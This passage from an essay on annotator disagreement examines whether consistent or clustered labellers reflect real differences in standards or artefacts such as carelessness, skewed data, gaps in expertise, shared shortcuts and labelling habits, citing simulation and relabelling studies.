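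Some evidence also suggests that the PluriHarms ratings contain more than passing impressions. Li, Mire and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 predict each person's ratings of new prompts. Its average error was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it saw examples of that person's own ratings, compared with 0.25 when it saw ratings averaged across people. A person's past ratings would not have helped if people had rated at random. However, part of the improvement may come from learning that someone tends to give high or low numbers, which needn't reflect a considered view about any particular prompt.

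Consistency checks also don't detect annotators who each interpret the question consistently but differently from one another, like the two for whom "helpful" meant different things. Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance. They suggest looking for it by interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or by testing whether people who give similar ratings overall respond differently to particular items.

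They also recommend a cheap routine check in which 5% to 8% of each person's items are repeats, with a minimum of 15 to 20. That should be enough to catch someone who answers at random, but it is too few to rank annotators precisely. An annotator who gives the same label 75% of the time in the long run will often score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 repeats.

### Fine labels change more than coarse ones

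People can also be inconsistent when judging something close to a physical fact. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) report that one of the researchers sorted webcam photographs of Mount Fuji by whether the view of the mountain was perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured, with a fifth class for unusable images. Three months later, the same person relabelled 232 of the photographs and changed 54% of the labels.

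Most of the changes between visibility classes were small. Of the 161 photographs that received one of the four visibility classes both times, 94% moved by at most one class. When the researchers merged the four classes into "good" and "poor", 89% of these photographs kept their label. These figures leave out the other 71 photographs, so we can't compare them directly with the 54%. If all 71 changed class, only about a third of the 161 did. Labels are also more likely to stay the same with two classes than with four, because there is only one boundary to cross.

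Student volunteers labelled photographs from the same archive, including some the researcher had already labelled. They matched the researcher's exact class 49% of the time and the good/poor grouping 90% of the time. On exact classes, the researcher agreed with the volunteers about as often as with the researcher's own earlier labels, although the two comparisons used different photographs. By the logic of switching rates, this would suggest that there were no lasting differences between the researcher and the volunteers.

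The researcher and the volunteers disagreed consistently in at least one way. When the researcher had called a view cloudy, volunteers called it obscured 59% of the time and cloudy only 21%. The same confusion appeared for every volunteer who had labelled more than 30 of these photographs. The researcher and the volunteers seem to have put the boundary between "cloudy" and "obscured" in different places, which an overall agreement rate does not show. Bible and colleagues suggest asking people for a visibility score from 0 to 100 and deriving the classes afterwards, so that the same cut-offs apply to everyone's scores.

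In the study by Shvets, the reader of Sumerian myths was also much more consistent in dividing the text than in assigning each segment one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". Over three rounds, five weeks to ten months apart, the reader's agreement with their own earlier work ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries and from 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

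In two of the three myths, the reader often moved the start of a function by one step, at 1.8 and 2.5 times the rate expected by chance. In the third, functions mostly began in the same places, but the reader sometimes swapped two neighbouring ones. Shvets designed the test for the one-step shifts after noticing them in the data, so the finding needs confirmation with other readers.

The reader had also devised the seven categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes. Shvets sees the variation as a record of interpretation, including places where more than one reading is legitimate. The changes may also come from vague boundaries between the categories. In the longest test of this, when the reader relabelled a passage, they chose the function of a neighbouring passage 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Three language models made similar changes when they repeated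 the task, and Shvets takes this as a sign that the scheme itself makes neighbouring functions easy to confuse. The reader could help settle the matter by looking at the old and new labels together, without dates, and marking every one they would still accept.

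## Stable groups of annotators that do not hold different truths

Asking people to relabel items and explain their answers is expensive, so researchers often look for pluralism in groups of like-minded annotators instead. The argument usually has four steps:

- Some annotators agree with each other more than with everyone else, so they form groups.
- The same groups appear again in new samples or on new items.
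- The groups therefore reflect a real difference between people.
- More than one answer is therefore legitimate.

Each step can fail. Statistical methods can split people into groups when they differ only by degree, and can make the same split in every sample. Even a real difference between people may be a difference in attention, habit or knowledge.

### One population cut into groups

A mixture model assumes that each group's distribution has a particular shape, usually a bell curve. If a single population has some other shape, two bell curves may describe it better than one. For example, if most annotators flag about the same number of comments and a few flag many more, one bell curve fits the long tail badly. The model then adds a second curve, and the strictest annotators show up as a separate group.

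Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, measured how often this happens when researchers sort people by how their scores change over time. They simulated the scores from a growth model by Bauer and Curran, who first exposed the problem. Every dataset contained one group. The table shows how often the BIC was better for two groups than for one when the fitted model assumed bell curves. A skewness of 0 means the scores are symmetric.

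| People | Skewness 0 | Skewness 1 | Skewness 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 68% | 32% |
| 200 | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| 800 | 3% | 15% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 86% | 100% |

A larger sample protects against finding a false second group when the population's scores follow a bell curve. When the scores are skewed, going from 200 people to 3,200 makes a false second group much more likely, because the larger sample gives stronger evidence against a single bell curve. The parametric bootstrap has the same weakness when it simulates data from one bell curve, and it also chose two groups every time in the largest and most skewed samples.

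To avoid this, the researchers fitted curves that can be lopsided and have heavy tails. With these curves, selecting the model by BIC never produced a false second group. But a researcher might not pick these curves, because in the skewed samples of 3,200 people, the model with the lowest average BIC had two groups with symmetric, heavy-tailed curves. The simulations also included no datasets with two real groups, so they don't show how often the more flexible curves would miss a second group that exists. In the reading scores of 3,856 children, the model with the best BIC had four, five or six groups, depending on the shape of the curves.

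Groups can still be a useful summary. A few groups can approximate continuous variation between people, as the bars of a histogram approximate a smooth curve. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) describe this use, but note that researchers often want to interpret the groups as literal subpopulations. *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* (2020) advises researchers to acknowledge that some of these models represent variation between individuals, not necessarily types of people. Classes of items can also approximate continuous variation. For Beath's X-rays, a continuous scale of decay fitted better than three classes did.

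*Latent class analysis was accurate but sensitive in data simulations* (2014) argues that earlier warnings about these methods may have been overstated, but concedes that the BIC alone can suggest more groups than are useful. The mixture model that separated Democratic from Republican senators without data on their parties shows that such methods can find distinct groups, but not how often they report groups where none exist. Mésidor, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Does group-based trajectory modeling estimate spurious trajectories?*, simulated six plausible scenarios and found that a related method can produce spurious groups in some circumstances.

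### Groups that recur in every sample

If the same groups keep appearing, they are unlikely to be a fluke. Researchers measure stability by drawing two samples, clustering each, and counting how often two people are together in one clustering but apart in the other. The clustering is stable if this rarely happens.

In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) show that a stable clustering can have the wrong number of groups. Their results cover methods such as k-means, which chooses *k* centres to minimise the average squared distance from each person to the nearest centre. With enough data, such a method is stable whenever there is one best solution, even if *k* is wrong. They prove that it is unstable when symmetries in the data make several solutions equally good. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so almost any number of groups could be stable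 in a large enough sample.

One of their examples is a population spread evenly along a line. For any *k*, k-means cuts the line into *k* equal parts. To apply this to annotators, suppose they all rank comments in the same order and differ only in how many they flag. The strictest annotator flags 60% of comments, the most lenient flags 20%, and the others are spread evenly in between. If we run k-means with two groups, it will put the boundary at 40% in every large sample. Two annotators from the same group will agree on 93% of comments on average, and two from different groups on 80%.

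Those figures would be the same next month, but they are not good evidence for two camps. An annotator who flags 39% of comments and one who flags 41% belong to different groups, yet they agree on 98% of comments. If we asked for three groups, we would get equally stable ones, with boundaries at 33% and 47%.

In another example, the population has two well-separated clusters, but the researcher asks for three. If the two clusters are equally large, k-means can split either one, so the result varies from sample to sample. If one is slightly larger, k-means always splits that one, so the wrong answer is stable.

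von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, gives the best reply to these results, which she helped to prove. They describe unlimited data and an algorithm that always finds the best solution. In practice, k-means starts from randomly chosen centres and can stop at a solution that is only locally best. If there are two distinct clusters and we ask for three, the starting centres can determine which cluster it splits, so repeated runs disagree. Samples are also finite, and a boundary that runs through a crowded region leaves many people close to it, who can change groups from one sample to the next. von Luxburg concludes that instability can often reveal that *k* is too large, but that stability doesn't show that *k* is large enough.

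This conclusion assumes well-separated clusters, but these annotators are evenly spread. With a modest sample, we might notice the problem because people near the 40% boundary keep changing groups, but this sign would almost disappear with a very large sample.

*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, 2020) proposes a stricter criterion, which requires that the clustering be stable and that no cluster can itself be stably divided. In a very large sample, the annotators spread evenly along the line would fail this test for every number of groups, because each part of the line can be divided again just as stably.

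The baseline for judging stability also matters. von Luxburg describes a common method that scrambles each variable separately to produce data without clusters. For labels, this would mean shuffling the answers to each item among the annotators, which would keep each item's votes the same but remove all lasting differences between annotators, including differences in skill. As with NUTMEG, labels simulated from a single-truth model would be a better comparison, provided the model includes differences in skill, strictness and item difficulty.

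### Careless annotators form groups too

The forty annotators who press "no" on every comment are an extremely stable group, and repeating the task later may not expose them. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) cites evidence that a person's carelessness can change during a survey, but also that traits such as conscientiousness predict it with some stability over time.

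Careless respondents can create false patterns in survey data. Many questionnaires include reversed items, such as "sad" in a test of happiness, and researchers flip the scores on these items so that a high number always means the same thing. When they then look for factors, which are sets of items whose answers rise and fall together, the reversed items often form a factor of their own. Careless answers can produce this factor, so it may not reflect a second trait.

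Schmitt and Stuits (1985), in *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, showed that a few careless people could be enough to produce a factor defined by reversed items. They simulated 400 people answering 30 items on a seven-point scale, with 4, 8 or 12 items reversed. The careless people read a few items, guessed what the questionnaire was about and answered all the rest in the same way, rather than at random. With no careless people, the reversed items were scattered across the factors. With 10% careless, the reversed items typically defined the first factor, and with 15% or 20%, all of them belonged to it.

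We can see why from the simulation's settings. After the scores were flipped, attentive people averaged 5 on the reversed items and careless people averaged 3, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in both groups. If a share $p$ of people are careless, two reversed items that are otherwise unrelated will have a correlation of

$$\frac{p(1-p)\times 2^2}{1.2^2+p(1-p)\times 2^2}$$

This is 0.20 when 10% of people are careless and 0.31 when 20% are. The reversed items then correlate, even if they have nothing else in common, because careless people answer them differently from attentive people.

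Schmitt and Stuits stress that they showed only what could happen, but later researchers looked for the effect in real answers. In *A little garbage in, lots of garbage out* (2020), Arias, Garrido and colleagues gave personality scales to samples of 725 and 405 people. Their mixture model flagged between 4.4% and 10% of people as careless, depending on the scale and the sample. None of the intended models fitted acceptably until these people were removed. Then all of them did, and the extra factors practically disappeared. This supports the earlier simulation, but the model flagged people for answering opposite items inconsistently, so removing them would weaken a factor made of reversed items even if some of them had answered carefully.

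Mixture models can also sort careless people into groups of their own. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* (2024) found seven groups of respondents, two of which answered the reversed items the same way as the other items. One of these two groups appeared confident in mathematics and the other didn't. Together they made up 9% of the sample, and both also scored high on separate measures of unusual answering. A researcher who looked only at the number of groups could have mistaken these two for distinct attitudes to mathematics.

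An attention check can identify careless people without relying on their other answers. Ertuna and colleagues put an instruction to choose "neutral" in the middle of a questionnaire for 1,112 Turkish students, and 126 (11.3%) chose something else. All six reversed items, which made up only a sixth of the questionnaire, were among the ten items that careless answers distorted most.

A single check misses some people. With five options, someone who clicks at random will pass a fifth of the time, and someone who always chooses "neutral" will pass every time. With yes/no labels, a random clicker passes each check half the time and has a 3% chance of passing five. Some of the checks must require a "yes", or the forty people who always press "no" will pass them all.

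Response times are less reliable. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* (2024) covers more than 33,000 short surveys in which students rated their moods. In the 0.13% of surveys where students spent a second or less per item, their ratings of "anxious" and "relaxed" were almost unrelated, which suggests that they weren't reading. Another 1.2% or so had nearly identical answers throughout, and in those surveys the two opposite moods had a correlation of 0.94. Comparing ratings of opposite moods therefore revealed a problem that a strict time limit would mostly have missed.

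Experienced annotators can also be fast without being careless. In the Setswana study, Abdulmumin and colleagues found almost the same distribution of labelling times for tweets on which all annotators agreed and tweets on which all disagreed. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but agreement was steady during the largest speed-up and fell most sharply after the annotators had stopped getting faster.

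Carelessness is unlikely to explain every large group of dissenting annotators. Ertuna and colleagues put its usual rate at 8% to 12%, although published estimates range from 3% to 46%. If forty out of a hundred annotators dissent in a well-run task, most of them are probably paying attention. Items with obvious answers can help confirm that they are.

### Experts and novices

Attentive annotators can still differ in what they know. Chew and colleagues imagine two people who each judge twice whether a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures. The one with medical knowledge answers "true" both times and the other answers "false" both times, so their disagreement is stable even though only one of them is right.

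A numerical example shows how closely a difference in expertise can resemble a difference in standards. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common, and compare two models:

- In the one-truth model, group 1 consists of experts who are always right. Group 2 consists of novices who are right on 64% of items, which are easy, and guess on the other 36%.
- In the two-truth model, each group has its own answer key, and the keys differ on a random 10% of items. Members of group 1 follow their key exactly. Members of group 2 follow theirs with 90% accuracy.

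Under the one-truth model, an expert and a novice agree on all the easy items and half the hard ones, which is 0.64 + 0.18, or 82% of the total. Two novices also agree 82% of the time. Under the two-truth model, two members of group 2 agree if both follow their key or both depart from it, which gives 0.81 + 0.01, or 82% again. A member of group 1 and a member of group 2 agree at the same rate, because the keys match on 90% of items. The other predictions are:

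| Observation | One truth | Two truths |
|---|---|---|
| Two members of group 1 agree | 100% | 100% |
| Three members of group 2 all agree | 73% | 73% |
| Four members of group 2 all agree | 68.5% | 65.6% |
| Four members of group 2 split two against two | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| Ten members of group 2 all agree | 64.1% | 34.9% |
| A member of group 2 gives a different answer when asked again | 18% | 18% |
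| A second member of group 2 also switches, on an item where one has switched | 50% | 18% |

With three annotators per item, the models predict exactly the same votes, so no number of items would distinguish them. With four annotators from group 2, about 100 items would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, because two-against-two splits are almost three times as common under one truth. Repeated labels can also distinguish the models if at least two people repeat the same items. In the one-truth model, all switching happens on the hard items, so if one novice switches on an item, another will switch on it half the time. In the two-truth model, switching is equally likely on every item.

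However, these tests show only whether mistakes cluster on certain items, not how many truths there are. Suppose there is one truth and 10% of items contain a trap. Novices answer those items wrongly 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time, while experts are still always right. This model makes the same predictions as the two-truth model in every row of the table, and would do so for any number of annotators and repeats.

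Even if there are no experts on whether a comment is insulting, some readers have relevant knowledge that others lack. A reader may not know a slang word, a dialect or the event that a joke refers to. If the comment contains a coded slur, the few people who recognise it will form a stable minority. The majority would probably change their answers if someone explained the term, which they wouldn't do if they just had a more lenient standard.

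### Habits of labelling

Annotators who know the same things and read an item in the same way can still fill in the form differently. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied how many labels people use. One of their datasets was GoEmotions, in which 82 annotators could label each text with several of 27 emotions. For each annotator, they averaged the difference between the number of labels the annotator gave a text and the average number others gave the same text. This kept annotators from seeming to use more labels just because they had received more emotional texts.

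Most of the 76 annotators with enough data were close to average. The middle half gave between 0.12 fewer and 0.10 more labels per text than other annotators. But one annotator gave 1.94 more, and the next highest gave 0.71 more. A long upper tail like this can cause a mixture of bell curves to fit an extra group.

Habits like these can produce a consistent split even among annotators who read every text the same way. Suppose all the annotators think that certain texts express mainly anger and a little disgust, but half of them tick only the main emotion and the other half tick both. On the "disgust" label, they will split evenly on every one of these texts, with the same people on each side.

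Öhman and colleagues also looked at six pairs of similar emotions, such as sadness and grief. After they adjusted for how many labels each person used overall, some annotators still combined one pair unusually often while keeping another pair apart. Chance would produce some of this variation, so it would be useful to check whether each person's habits in one half of the texts predict their habits in the other half. A consistent habit could mean someone has a distinctive idea of grief, or just that they think one label is enough.

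The researchers call these patterns "signatures", not causes. They say that to separate the possible causes, annotators would have to relabel texts in random order, with controlled changes to the context and to how the labels appear.

Missing answers can also make an annotator seem to disagree with the others. In another of their datasets, three annotators labelled 1,677 passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one gave an emotion for only 184. If we count the blanks as "no emotion", this annotator seems to find almost no emotion in the book. On a scale from 0 to 1, this annotator's agreement with each of the other two was about 0.08 for the whole book and just under 0.4 for the 184 passages. Agreement between the other two also rose on those passages, from 0.38 to 0.49, so the passages may have been easier.

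All three annotators were women in their mid-twenties, native speakers of English and members of the same research group. But one of the two thorough annotators never combined anger with joy, while the other combined them 1.31 times as often as expected by chance. People with similar backgrounds can therefore have quite different labelling habits.

### Shared training and shared shortcuts

Training can give annotators a common rule that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The Setswana annotators practised on 65 tweets in two rounds and discussed their disagreements between rounds. This is good practice, but some of their later agreement may reflect what they decided in those discussions. If a company trains two teams separately, one may learn to count sarcasm as an insult and the other may learn to ignore it. The teams will then disagree consistently and give clear reasons, but either would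 change its answers if the company asked for the other rule.

Working conditions may also affect how often annotators agree. Abdulmumin and colleagues found an agreement of 0.98 on tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute of each other, compared with 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The annotators couldn't see one another's labels in the software, but they may have been working side by side or talking about the tweets. The difference may also have come from fatigue, because the annotators tended to label the early batches closer together in time. Under either explanation, two people in an office could agree unusually often without having the same standard.

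Shared shortcuts are harder to notice because they can make people look reliable. Suppose some annotators call a comment insulting whenever it contains a swear word, which is wrong for 10% of comments. They will always agree with each other. Other annotators read each comment properly but make mistakes on 10% of them. The labels match the two-truth model exactly, with the people who use the shortcut as group 1. A researcher who judged annotators by their consistency would trust group 1 more, even though its members don't read the comments properly.

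### What would favour different standards

Stable groups are still some evidence of pluralism, because people with different lasting standards will often form them. This evidence is weaker the more often other causes also produce stable groups. Suppose stable groups appear in 90% of tasks where annotators have different standards and in 60% of tasks where they don't. Finding such groups then raises the odds of different standards by a factor of only 1.5. Now suppose stable groups appear and pass further checks in 75% of tasks of the first kind but only 15% of the second. Finding groups that pass would raise the odds by a factor of 5 instead of 1.5. These percentages are made up, but they show why it is worth designing checks that groups with other causes are likely to fail.

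| Why the group dissents | Does it predict answers to new disputed items? | Does it pass attention checks? | What happens after a relevant explanation or clearer instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing "no" every time | Yes | No | Probably little change |
| Guessing on hard items | No | Usually | Should improve if knowledge was missing |
| Missing the same reference | Yes | Usually | Most should change their answers |
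| Learning a different rule in training | Yes | Yes | Should adopt the intended rule |
| Using the same shortcut | Yes | Sometimes | May change if they read more closely |
| Holding a different standard | Yes | Yes | Most should keep their answers |

Prediction is most informative when both the annotators and the items are new. Researchers could assign new annotators to groups using one set of comments, then test them on other comments where most of group 2 disagrees with group 1. A new member of group 2 will side with the group's majority half the time if the group is guessing, and about 90% of the time under the two-truth model. A rate near 90% would rule out guessing, but not a trap or a shortcut.

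Asking annotators for their reasons can help separate mistakes from real disagreements. An annotator who missed a slang word will often recognise the mistake when someone explains it, while one who thinks mild mockery isn't insulting can understand the objection and still disagree. However, people may give in to a confident explanation, or invent a respectable reason for an answer they reached by a shortcut. Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the comment. If an annotator claims to object to the contempt in a remark, removing a swear word but not the contempt shouldn't change the answer.

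Clarifying the instructions can remove a difference in standards as well as a misunderstanding. If the new instructions say that all mockery counts as an insult, lenient annotators may comply without changing their minds. It would be better to explain what the comment means, make clear whose judgement is wanted (for example, by asking "Would you personally find this insulting?"), and let annotators decide where to draw the line. If the groups still disagree, and their members pass check questions whose correct answers include both "yes" and "no", different standards become a much better explanation than confusion or carelessness.

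A group could pass all these checks and still hold a standard that many people would reject. Suppose some attentive annotators consistently say that slurs against one minority aren't insulting, and can explain why they think so. Their answers accurately reflect their own views, but if the labels are meant to enforce a rule against slurs, those answers are wrong however stable the group is.
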